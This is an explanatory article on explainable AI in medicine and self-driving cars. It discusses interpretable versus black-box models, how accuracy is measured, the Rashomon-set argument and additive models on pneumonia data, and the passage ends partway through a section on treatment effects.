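# Explaining AI decisions in healthcare and autonomous driving, and the accuracy of interpretable models

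## What it means to explain an AI decision in a hospital or a car

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for what an AI system did. Medicine and driving are important applications of it because a wrong output in either can injure someone. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation broadly, as information that gives a person all or part of the reason for an outcome in a form they can follow. It may be text, speech or a picture.

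Suppose a woman comes into a hospital overnight with pneumonia, and a model estimates from her record that she has a 12% risk of dying during her stay. Her doctor wants to know whether the number reflects something the ward has already treated, a mistyped blood result, or a danger that nobody has noticed. She and her family may want to know why she is not going to intensive care, and whether anyone can correct the record if it is wrong. The team that built the model worries that it may be producing sensible numbers for bad reasons.

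When a driverless car brakes hard for a shape at the kerb, the passenger wants to know whether something is wrong. An engineer wants to know whether the software classified the shape as a child, a bin bag or a shadow. If another car runs into the driverless car from behind, an investigator will want to know, months later, what the sensors recorded and which part of the software ordered the braking.

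AI is already in use in both medicine and driving. Waymo had driverless taxis in 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

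### The kinds of model

A model for patient records works from a table, with one row per patient and one column per fact. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a heart disease dataset for teaching, with 1,189 rows and 11 columns of inputs, including age, cholesterol and type of chest pain. Logistic regression, the traditional method, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the inputs. It can pick up thresholds and combinations of inputs that a weighted sum misses, but it has no single sum that a person can read.

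Every column in a table of patient data means something to a doctor. But a network for chest X-rays starts from pixels, which individually mean nothing to a radiologist, and during training it forms its own unnamed intermediate features.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate text piece by piece, so they can produce a justification as easily as an answer. They are a form of generative AI, which produces new text or images. In a 2024 survey of 2,174 US hospitals, 31.5% had generative AI in their record systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no FDA-authorized generative AI device.

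*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the move in driving software from separate components towards single networks. In a modular system, perception finds and labels objects, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning picks a path. An engineer can open the log between two stages and see, for example, that perception labelled a shape at the kerb as a pedestrian. The stages may themselves be neural networks, so the log records what passed between them but not how each one arrived at its output. Mistakes also carry through to later stages, which Hu and colleagues point out can amplify noise from perception.

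An end-to-end driving model replaces the separate stages with one trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path. The engineer then has no labelled intermediate output to inspect, unless the designers add one.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and text and produces both text and movements, so a car that uses one could give a written reason for braking. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a VLA from NVIDIA that takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, generates a short text linking what is on the road to a driving decision, and then generates a path for roughly the next six seconds. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the component that generates the path has access to the model's internal representation of the whole sequence, including the images and the written reason. The reason can therefore influence the path, but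 the path can also depend mostly on the images. NVIDIA added a training stage that rewards agreement between the reason and the path, which suggests that the two don't always agree without it.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to follow its calculation, so it needs no separate explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice, a three-rule model that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A reader can check any prediction by hand. The hospital counterpart is the point score, a short table of whole-number points that a clinician adds up to estimate a patient's risk.

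Rudin calls a model a black box if its calculation is too complex for a person to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. A secret model might be simple, in which case publishing it would be enough to let people follow its calculation.

When a model is too complex to understand directly, people use a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the model has been trained. Many of these methods change the inputs, record how the output changes and summarise the pattern. They do not need access to the model's internals and work on a system already in service, which is a large practical advantage. However, the explanation can be wrong even when the prediction is right.

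The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Rudin describes a spectrum, from models that a person can understand as a whole to models with only a light constraint, such as a rule that the output must never fall as a particular input rises. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verification. Their example is attention, a mechanism in many neural networks that gives more weight to some parts of the input than to others. Some researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on this. Interpretability also depends on the reader. Omeiza and colleagues assume that interpretable models are mostly legible to developers, and do not expect laypeople to understand them quickly.

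Explanations themselves take a handful of forms:

- A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for one prediction. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10% and one patient's is 15%, because age adds two points, blood pressure adds four and current medication takes one off.
- A heat map is a feature attribution for an image, and colours the regions that supposedly mattered, such as the base of one lung or a patch of pavement.
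- A similar example is a stored case that resembles the present one, such as an earlier scan with a known diagnosis.
- A counterfactual states what would have had to be different for the output to change: had the shape been a metre further from the road, the car would have kept going.
- A written reason puts the decision into a sentence, for instance that the car is slowing because a pedestrian may step out.

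Attributions produced in different ways can look identical on a screen. An attribution for a logistic regression follows directly from the weights in the model's own sum, while one for a random forest usually comes from a post-hoc method. Padmanabhan and colleagues stress that both kinds describe associations the model has learned, not causes. The four points attributed to blood pressure do not mean that treating it would lower the patient's risk by four points.

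### Who wants an explanation, and what for

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) considers a clinician who receives a high-risk alert and has to respond quickly. The clinician has deep medical training but little knowledge of machine learning, and needs to understand the prediction just well enough to decide whether to intervene. The paper then points out that designers who focus on this user overlook the patient. A patient who wants to contest a decision has little use for a chart that helps a doctor act within a minute. She needs to know which facts about her went into the model, whether they are correct, and what would have changed the result.

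Developers want to see patterns across thousands of cases because they are looking for errors that no single case would reveal. Padmanabhan and colleagues mention a pneumonia network that relied on hospital-specific marks on the X-rays instead of signs of disease.

For cars, Omeiza and colleagues sort the users of explanations into three groups: people in or near the vehicle, the engineers and technicians who build and repair it, and a group of regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers. Needs differ even within the first group. A safety driver, who sits in the car ready to take over, has a second or two to decide whether to do so. A passenger has no controls and mainly wants to know how far to trust the ride. An investigator has more time but may have no witness. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, illustrates this with the "Molly problem",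 in which a girl crossing a road alone is hit by an unoccupied self-driving vehicle and nobody sees it happen. Most of the evidence is then the car's record of what it detected and which road rules it applied. A regulator cares less about one braking event than about whether the whole system complies with the rules.

Researchers often don't specify who an explanation is for. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) reviewed 135 papers and found that only 67 specified this.

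### Three tests of usefulness

An explanation can be tested on three points: whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the model's output, whether its user can understand it, and whether its user makes better decisions with it than without it. These need different kinds of evidence. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) proposed a related scheme for researchers, ranging from experiments with experts on their real task, through simpler tasks with ordinary people, to measurements that involve no people. Only trials with people can show whether decisions improve. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who need an explanation don't already know how the model works and so can judge only how convincing the explanation is.

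An explanation can easily be faithful to a model but impossible to understand, as a printout of every weight in a large network would be. Rudin describes a thought experiment with the opposite problem. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule about race. That rule would be simple to understand and would often match the first model's output, but it would misdescribe how that model made its predictions. Heat maps can also fall short. Rudin shows two for one photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Both may mark the right region, but neither shows what the network did with it.

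An unfaithful explanation can improve users' decisions, so better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over a text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted, and their decisions improve, although the highlighted text had nothing to do with the model's output.

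There is also experimental evidence that a faithful explanation can fail to help people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomized experiments in which 3,800 laypeople priced New York apartments with a model's help. Apart from one group who saw the advice labelled as a human expert's, and comparison groups without a model, participants differed only in whether they saw two inputs or eight and whether the model's weights were visible. The visible weights were the model itself, so the explanation was faithful. People who saw two inputs and the weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw eight inputs and no weights. When the model badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people in the first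 two experiments who could see the weights corrected the error less than people who could not.

Too much detail probably caused the gap, which essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the odd layout. People also understood the model least when the display showed eight inputs and their weights, so a display can be faithful to a model without helping people understand it. The participants were online volunteers pricing flats for a small fee, so we can infer little about doctors on a ward from the size of the effect. But because participants were randomly assigned, the result is hard to attribute to anything except the display, and it is enough to establish that understanding a model and catching its mistakes are separate skills. Researchers call it overreliance when people follow an AI's advice even though it is wrong. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) cites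 other studies in which an explanation that did not fit its reader led to inappropriate reliance, even though its evidence was technically correct.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Whether an interpretable model is less accurate than other models depends on how one measures accuracy. Medical studies commonly report AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives five patients risks of death of 3%, 8%, 12%, 20% and 30%, and the patients at 12% and 30% die. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The patient at 30% ranks above all three survivors, and the patient at 12% ranks above two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0.

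AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, which is a serious limitation for a doctor looking at a figure of 12%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, its AUC was 0.91. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then come near the 10% threshold that doctors often use when choosing more extensive surgery. Two models with the same AUC may therefore lead to different treatment. AUC doesn't measure calibration, which requires that about 12 in 100 patients given a risk of 12% should have the outcome. The paper also notes that no AUC value marks the point where a model becomes useful, because AUC ignores the relative harm of a missed cancer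 and a needless operation.

Driving has no single equivalent. Researchers can run an open-loop test, which compares a model's planned path with the one in a recorded drive, or a closed-loop test, which lets the model's actions change what happens next, usually in a simulator. The choice matters a lot for the car that braked at the kerb, because in a recording the car behind doesn't react to the model's braking.

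## Arguments for and against requiring interpretable models

In 2018 Rudin proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require developers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The stronger rule sacrifices no accuracy, by definition, but it would prohibit few black boxes if accurate interpretable models are rare. Statisticians have argued for 25 years about whether to expect such models. Separately, philosophers and medical researchers disagree about whether a black box that has done well in careful tests needs to be replaced or explained.

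### Breiman's case for complexity

Breiman (2001), the statistician who invented the random forest, made the best-known case for complex models in *Statistical Modeling*. He wrote that simple and interpretable functions "do not make the most accurate predictors". He graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

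He compared single trees with forests on ten datasets, and the forest made fewer errors on all ten. The size of the gap varied a lot, as four of them show:

| Task | Single tree: errors | Random forest: errors |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Type of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% |

Breiman also used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. Predicting that everyone survives would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression with 19 inputs was wrong 17.4% of the time and a random forest 12.3%, a difference of about eight patients. The forest identified two closely related inputs as important. When Breiman ran logistic regression on only one of them, its error fell to 15.7%, which was lower than with all 19 inputs and closed a third of the gap with the forest. He took this as evidence that forests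 are good at identifying which inputs matter. The result also weakens the claim that accuracy needs complexity, although 155 patients are too few for a firm conclusion either way.

In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, Bruce Hoadley, who worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, described a scorecard that added up points for 27 facts about a borrower. It slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data, so adding up points did not reduce accuracy in this case. However, the scorecard had 162 separate point values, and a shorter, more traditional scorecard performed worse.

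Breiman thought that Fair, Isaac's scorecards were an exception. Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that they are the norm, and that Breiman compared forests with weak versions of simple models. His trees came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that builds a tree by rules of thumb rather than searching for the best tree overall. Newer algorithms can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes. Logistic regression is limited because its score has to rise or fall in a straight line with an input such as age. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per input, so the effect of age can level off, and a person can still read each curve on a graph.

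This is a good objection to Breiman's evidence, but it doesn't show that better simple models usually exist. Rudin supports that claim with examples and a general argument. One example is the three-rule arrest model. On data from a Florida county, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a secret score with more than 130 inputs that US courts use in bail and parole decisions.

### The Rashomon set

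The general argument starts from Breiman's own observation that many different models can be nearly as accurate as the best one. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs out of 30, and usually many of them give nearly the same error as the best choice. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses tell different stories about one crime. He treated it as a warning, because the inputs that seem to matter differ from one model to the next. Rudin sees it as an opportunity, since if a great many models are nearly as good as the best one, some of them are probably simple.

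The Rashomon set is the set of those nearly-as-good models. In the notation of Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, it contains every model f for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

Here f is any model of the kind being considered, such as any tree up to a certain size. L is the loss, which measures how badly a model does on the data, for instance by the share of patients it gets wrong. The best model is f*, and ε (epsilon) is the extra loss the analyst will tolerate. If the best model gets 30% of patients wrong and ε is three percentage points, the set contains every model that gets 33% or fewer wrong.

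Models differ less in accuracy when the data are noisy, meaning that the recorded inputs don't fully determine the outcome. If two patients have identical records and only one of them dies, every model will be wrong about one of them.

Suppose a complex model is wrong about 10% of patients and a point score is wrong about 14%. With a margin of three percentage points, the point score is outside the Rashomon set. Now suppose chance reverses a quarter of the outcomes. The complex model is wrong about 10% of the unreversed cases and 90% of the reversed ones, so its error is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%. The same calculation gives 32% for the point score. The gap has shrunk from four percentage points to two, so the point score is now in the set.

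The advantage of the complex model depends on where the noise comes from. If the noise is real chance in who survives, a hospital could gain only two points from the complex model. But if clerks entered a quarter of the outcomes wrongly, the complex model is still four points better at predicting what happened to patients, and errors in the records halve its measured advantage. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, suspect that real datasets contain both kinds of noise, and cite reports of wrong labels in 8% to 38.5% of cases.

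Their own argument also takes in how analysts react to noise:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error depend more on luck. In a sample of 500 patients, a true error rate of 5% typically varies by about one percentage point, and a rate of 30% by about two.
2. A complex model has more freedom to fit these accidents, so it does worse on new patients than on the ones in its training data.
3. An analyst who checks the model on held-out patients notices this and switches to a simpler kind of model, such as shallower trees.
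4. Among simpler models, a larger share are close to the best, which makes it more likely that an even simpler one is among them.

When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the usual checking procedure selected shallower trees. Across 14 datasets, the share of trees that were nearly as good as the best one fell as the researchers allowed deeper trees.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives numbers that illustrate why, when there are many good models, at least one simple model is likely to be good. Suppose there are 100,000 possible models, of which 1% are good and 526 are simple. If the simple ones are a random sample, the chance that all of them are bad is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the models are good, there must be 5,156 simple ones for that chance to be similarly low.

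The researchers call this set-up artificial because simple models are not a random sample. Point scores might all lie in a region with no good models. Their more realistic theorem therefore adds two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change to a model must change its loss only slightly. The first condition is often plausible for a single input. If risk rises with age from 0% to 40%, a point score with ten flat steps can stay within two percentage points of the curve at every age. But if the risk depends on an unusual combination of five blood results, a table that scores each result separately may not come close to the complex model.

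### The limits of the argument

Analysts can rarely check these conditions in advance, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledged in 2019. They suggested running several standard methods first. If all of them perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for. In 2023, Semenova and colleagues acknowledged that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds.

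A high error rate alone doesn't prove that a simple model will do as well as a complex one. In Breiman's comparison, the diabetes and letters rows fit the noise argument, since the forest gained little on diabetes, where errors were common, and a lot on letters, where they were rare. But errors were also common in the glass data, and there the forest gained more than eight points. That dataset has only 214 samples in six classes, so the errors may come from too little data rather than noise, and a better algorithm might have found a better tree.

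Even if a good simple model exists, finding it can be hard. A point score that gives each of ten inputs a whole number from −10 to 10 has about 17 trillion possible versions. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months adding, removing and rounding by hand to build such a score. Specialised algorithms can now solve problems of moderate size in minutes, but she concedes that many organisations have no analysts trained to use them.

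The meaning of "interpretable" also varies. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, say that making a model very short almost always reduces its accuracy, but that there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Both statements can be true because they count a model as interpretable if it follows any constraint that helps people in its field understand it, and shortness is only one such constraint. A scorecard with 162 point values is interpretable to a credit analyst at a desk, but a doctor adding up points at a bedside needs a much shorter one, and accuracy is most likely to fall in that case.

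The Rashomon effect also limits what people can learn from an interpretable model. A point score shows exactly how each input contributes to the total, but an equally accurate score might use other inputs and so explain the same patient's result differently. Poiret and colleagues compared feature attributions for the best-performing models on five public datasets. Attributions varied widely when the models had fewer than 128 training cases, and agreed more as the data grew. A small hospital that fits its own point score should therefore not treat the score's inputs as the causes of death among its patients.

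Rudin also expects interpretable models to be accurate because people can repair a model they can read. She worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records that went back to the nineteenth century. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but power engineers could comment on the simple models, and their comments exposed faults in the data. Fixing those faults improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. This is one team's experience without a comparison group, and a team with a black box and good data checks might have found some of the same faults. But it points to a benefit that most accuracy comparisons miss, because they give every method the same fixed dataset.

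### Images and language

In her 2025 paper, Rudin limits her claim that noise helps simple models. She treats image recognition and language as problems with little noise, because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, and she accepts that enormously complex neural networks dominate both.

Medicine and driving both involve some questions with little noise and others with a lot. Whether an X-ray shows a broken wrist is a question with little noise, like the one about the chair. Whether a woman with a clear mammogram will have cancer in five years is a noisy question about an image. A driverless car has to recognise a pedestrian, which involves little noise, and predict whether he will step off the kerb, which involves a lot. For noisy questions about images, many models may well be almost equally accurate. But a point score can't make use of raw pixels, so the condition that a simple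 model must be able to approximate the complex one probably fails.

For images, Rudin therefore argues separately that researchers have built interpretable networks that work. A prototype network stores parts of its training images and compares parts of a new image with them. She shows one that classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples. The network adds up the weighted similarities to get its answer, so the comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation produced afterwards. She reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from, though harder to train.

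This is better evidence than a theorem about what might exist, but the networks are interpretable in a weaker sense than a point score. A radiologist could see that the network matched a patch of lung to a stored patch, but not what the match was based on. Both patches might show the same disease, or both images might come from the same scanner.

### Whether good test results are enough

Opponents of an interpretability requirement argue that medicine should judge an AI system as it judges a drug, by testing whether it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for decades without being sure why it works. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a theory about how the disease returned, until trials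 refuted the theory.

Opponents of requiring interpretable models argue that choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it leads to more deaths. If a black box finds 90 of 100 cancers and an interpretable model finds 87, choosing the interpretable model means missing three more cancers. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to the charge that putting interpretability first is a "lethal prejudice".

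The comparison with drugs holds only for models that have been tested as thoroughly as drugs. A drug trial measures whether patients get better, which an AUC calculated from old records does not. A model's accuracy can also drop when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment, whereas a tablet is chemically the same in every hospital. Careful defenders of black boxes accept much of this and want trials that compare a system with ordinary care, approval only for the tested use, and repeated checks afterwards. Few people would object to an opaque model that met these conditions, but the comparison with drugs does not support using one that has only a good AUC.

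The two sides also draw different lessons from a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. A patient with asthma might die if a doctor sent her home because of the low score. Supporters of interpretable models say this shows why people need to be able to read and correct a model. Their opponents answer that the network correctly predicted deaths under usual care, and that the danger lay in using it to decide who needs that care.

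The opponents are right about the cause, but the problem is harder to catch than they suggest. To test whether the network can decide who needs intensive care, researchers would have to know how patients with asthma do without that care, and no ethical trial would withhold it. Someone who reads "asthma lowers risk" in an interpretable model can spot the problem without such a trial, but only if they know enough medicine to find the rule odd. They could still miss errors that look plausible.

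### Whether to explain a black box instead

Rudin argues that a hospital can't fully combine the benefits of black-box and interpretable models by adding a post-hoc explanation to a black box. An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. If the explanation matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which. The hospital also has to check two models instead of one.

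This is a strong objection to explanations that imitate the whole model, but it applies less well to claims about a single decision. Anyone with access to the model can check exactly whether "with a normal blood result, this patient's risk would have been 7%" by changing the input and running the model again. Rudin objects that such counterfactuals leave out too much. They don't help a doctor combine the score with something that isn't in the record, because the doctor can't see what the model has already taken into account. Rudin does allow post-hoc explanations one use, saying that even they would have exposed the X-ray network that relied on marks such as the word "portable" instead of signs of disease.

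Several critics in medicine and law share her distrust of post-hoc explanations. They warn that a plausible explanation reassures a doctor whether or not the output is right, so a legal duty to explain black boxes could make care less safe. She would replace the black box with an interpretable model, but they would often keep it, drop the explanation and rely on trials. Which approach is better depends largely on whether an interpretable model can be as accurate. If one can, there is little reason to keep the black box, and if not, replacing it reduces accuracy.

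Hatherley and colleagues answer the "lethal prejudice" charge by arguing that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers should take this into account. Suppose that doctors working alone are right 80% of the time, and that whether they follow a model doesn't depend on whether it is right. If they follow a black box that is right 90% of the time in half of their cases, they will be right 85% of the time. If they follow an interpretable model that is right 88% of the time in nine cases out of ten, they will be right about 87% of the time, so the less accurate model leads to better decisions. This argument assumes that doctors will follow an interpretable model more often, but the apartment-pricing experiments did not show this effect in laypeople.

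### Reasons that a patient could use

Patients have their own interest in knowing the reasons for a medical decision, because without them it is hard to challenge the decision or take part in it. Rudin and colleagues give the example of fertility clinics that use black-box models to help select embryos. Prospective parents can't discuss the choice in depth, because neither they nor the clinic's staff know the reasons for it.

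Mistakes in the inputs are easier to catch when a model is interpretable. Rudin considers a 1% error rate in filling in the COMPAS survey, which has about 130 entries. If the errors are independent, about 73% of surveys would contain at least one. With a three-rule model, a defendant could check every input and the result in a minute.

Patients can get some errors corrected without an interpretable model. Suppose the woman with pneumonia has a 12% risk on her record because someone mistyped a blood result. She needs to see the result, have it corrected and have the hospital run the model again, all of which is possible with a black box. But if she objects to the rule itself, for example because the model lowers her estimated risk when she has asthma, she or her doctor has to know that the model treats asthma this way, and a black box doesn't show them that.

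Doctors can't always fully explain their judgements either, and people accept this in medicine. But a patient can question the doctor, ask for a second opinion and hold the doctor responsible. A hospital could keep these protections by leaving the decision with a doctor who is free to overrule the model, though they are weaker if the doctor nearly always follows the model.

Rudin and colleagues favor interpretable models except for low-stakes uses such as advertising, and for outputs that a person can easily check, such as an outline of the chambers of a heart. They make no exception for self-driving cars, however reliable, because a failure of the vision system could cause a crash that nobody could explain. A good log would partly explain such a crash.

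Trials can estimate how many deaths a more accurate black box would prevent and how many wrong decisions patients would overturn if they could read the model, but they can't determine how many overturned decisions are worth one prevented death. Complaints to the hospital are also a poor guide to this tradeoff, because a patient who finds a mistake in her record can complain, but the family of a patient whom a more accurate model would have saved will probably never know.

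## Accuracy of interpretable models on patient records

In three large comparisons on patient records, the best interpretable model's AUC was between 0.004 lower and 0.008 higher than the best black box's. All three comparisons included additive models, which add up one curve per input. Point scores short enough to fit on a card are usually a little less accurate than additive models, although new algorithms produce better scores than several that intensive care units already use.

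### How additive models work

The formula for a generalized additive model (GAM) with some two-input terms is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

In a model that predicts deaths, y is 1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who survives, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death. The function g converts this probability into log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. The starting value β₀ corresponds to the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much a value of input j, such as an age of 86, adds to or subtracts from the log odds. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs, and a person can read it from a coloured grid.

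The pneumonia model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) works in log odds, which keeps the final probability between 0 and 100% however many terms the model adds. The average risk of death is 10.9%, or about −2.1 in log odds. An age of 86 adds 0.35, so a patient who is otherwise average has a total of about −1.75, which is a risk of 15%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1.0 more, which raises the risk to about 32% or more.

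Logistic regression is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line. Rudin and colleagues note that point scores are also GAMs, because they are linear models with whole-number weights. These models therefore differ in how freely each curve can bend.

The most accurate GAMs learn their curves with boosted decision trees:

1. The algorithm starts with flat curves, so every patient gets the average risk.
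2. It picks one input, such as age, and builds a very small tree that can only ask about age. The tree divides the patients into a few age ranges and estimates how far off the current predictions are in each.
3. It adds a small part of this correction to the age curve, moves on to the next input, and keeps cycling through all of them.
4. It then looks for pairs of inputs that explain the remaining errors, and keeps as many of the best pairs as improve predictions on held-out patients.

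The model is built from many small corrections. In *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026) added 1% of each correction and allowed up to 5,000 rounds. A random forest or an ordinary boosted model also combines many trees, but its trees mix inputs, so nobody can separate out the effect of age. In this model, each age tree uses only age, and adding up all the age trees gives one line on a graph.

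Researchers usually repeat the procedure on random resamples of the patients and average the curves. If the estimated risk at age 100 varies widely between resamples, the graph shows a wide error bar there. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM fitted this way. Caruana and colleagues call theirs a GA2M, a GAM with two-input terms.

The older way to fit a GAM uses splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces, and a newer way uses averaged, boosted trees. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) was the first large comparison of the two, and the trees did very well. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found that a spline model was closer in accuracy to logistic regression than to the GA2M. Splines also smooth over sudden jumps in risk, some of which were informative.

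### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the team decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients, because of a finding about asthma.

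A separate model made of readable rules revealed the problem, which nobody had found by looking at a network. Trained on the project's data, it included the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The researchers concluded that the networks must have learned the same thing. The rule was true of the data only because these patients usually went straight to intensive care, so using a model to send them home would have deprived them of that care.

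The team knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as retraining it without that input. They worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. For example, if pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home too. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

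Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets two decades later. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, with 46 inputs per patient. They trained models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| GAM without pairs | 0.854 |
| GA2M with ten pairs | 0.858 |

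The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them roughly level with the GA2M. The order of the models in the table is uncertain because the test set included only about 470 deaths. Chance could easily move any one of these figures by 0.01, though it would affect the differences between models less because all the models were tested on the same patients. The safest conclusion is that this test detected no loss of accuracy from using the GA2M.

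Most of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression seems to come from the shape of its curves. Medical experts had prepared the data for logistic regression by dividing each continuous input into bands, such as ages 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of the 0.014 gap between the two models.

The GA2M also learned that asthma lowers risk. An expert can fix this by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises risk. Deleting the term leaves the other curves unchanged, and the average predicted risk stays about right because every term averages zero across the training patients. Retraining the model without the asthma column could instead let related inputs such as wheezing absorb part of the effect. Deletion is only a partial repair, since the model then treats patients with asthma as if asthma made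 no difference. A doctor who thinks these patients are in more danger has to decide how much risk to add, and she can't get that amount from the data.

In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. Researchers on the 1990s project hadn't noticed either effect. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape, which led the researchers to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered zero for every normal rate. A black-box model would have used the same values without giving anyone a reason to check them.

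Checking a model for errors gets harder as the model grows. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs and almost 200,000 training patients. The GA2M and boosted trees both had an AUC of 0.783, but the GA2M had 4,456 terms. A doctor can still see which terms contributed most to any one patient's predicted risk. One patient with a predicted risk of 93% had been an inpatient 40 times, 19 of them in the past year, which is an easy reason to understand. But to find another error like the asthma one before the model is used, a doctor would have to look through thousands of graphs.

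### Treatment effects in the curves

The asthma pattern is an example of a general problem with hospital data, in which patients who get effective treatment look as though they were never in danger. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) used EBMs to search for such patterns systematically in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. They started from the observation that doctors often begin a treatment when a test result passes a round number. The underlying danger rises smoothly, so a sudden drop in deaths just above a round number suggests that treatment starts there. If the treatment works well, patients just below the threshold might have benefited from it too.

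The researchers tested the learned curves for two irregularities, jumps and reversals. To detect a jump, they replaced it with a straight ramp and compared how well the two versions of the curve fitted the data. To detect a reversal, they looked for places where a rising curve turned downwards. They applied both tests to the old pneumonia data and to three sets of intensive-care records collected over several decades at one Boston hospital.

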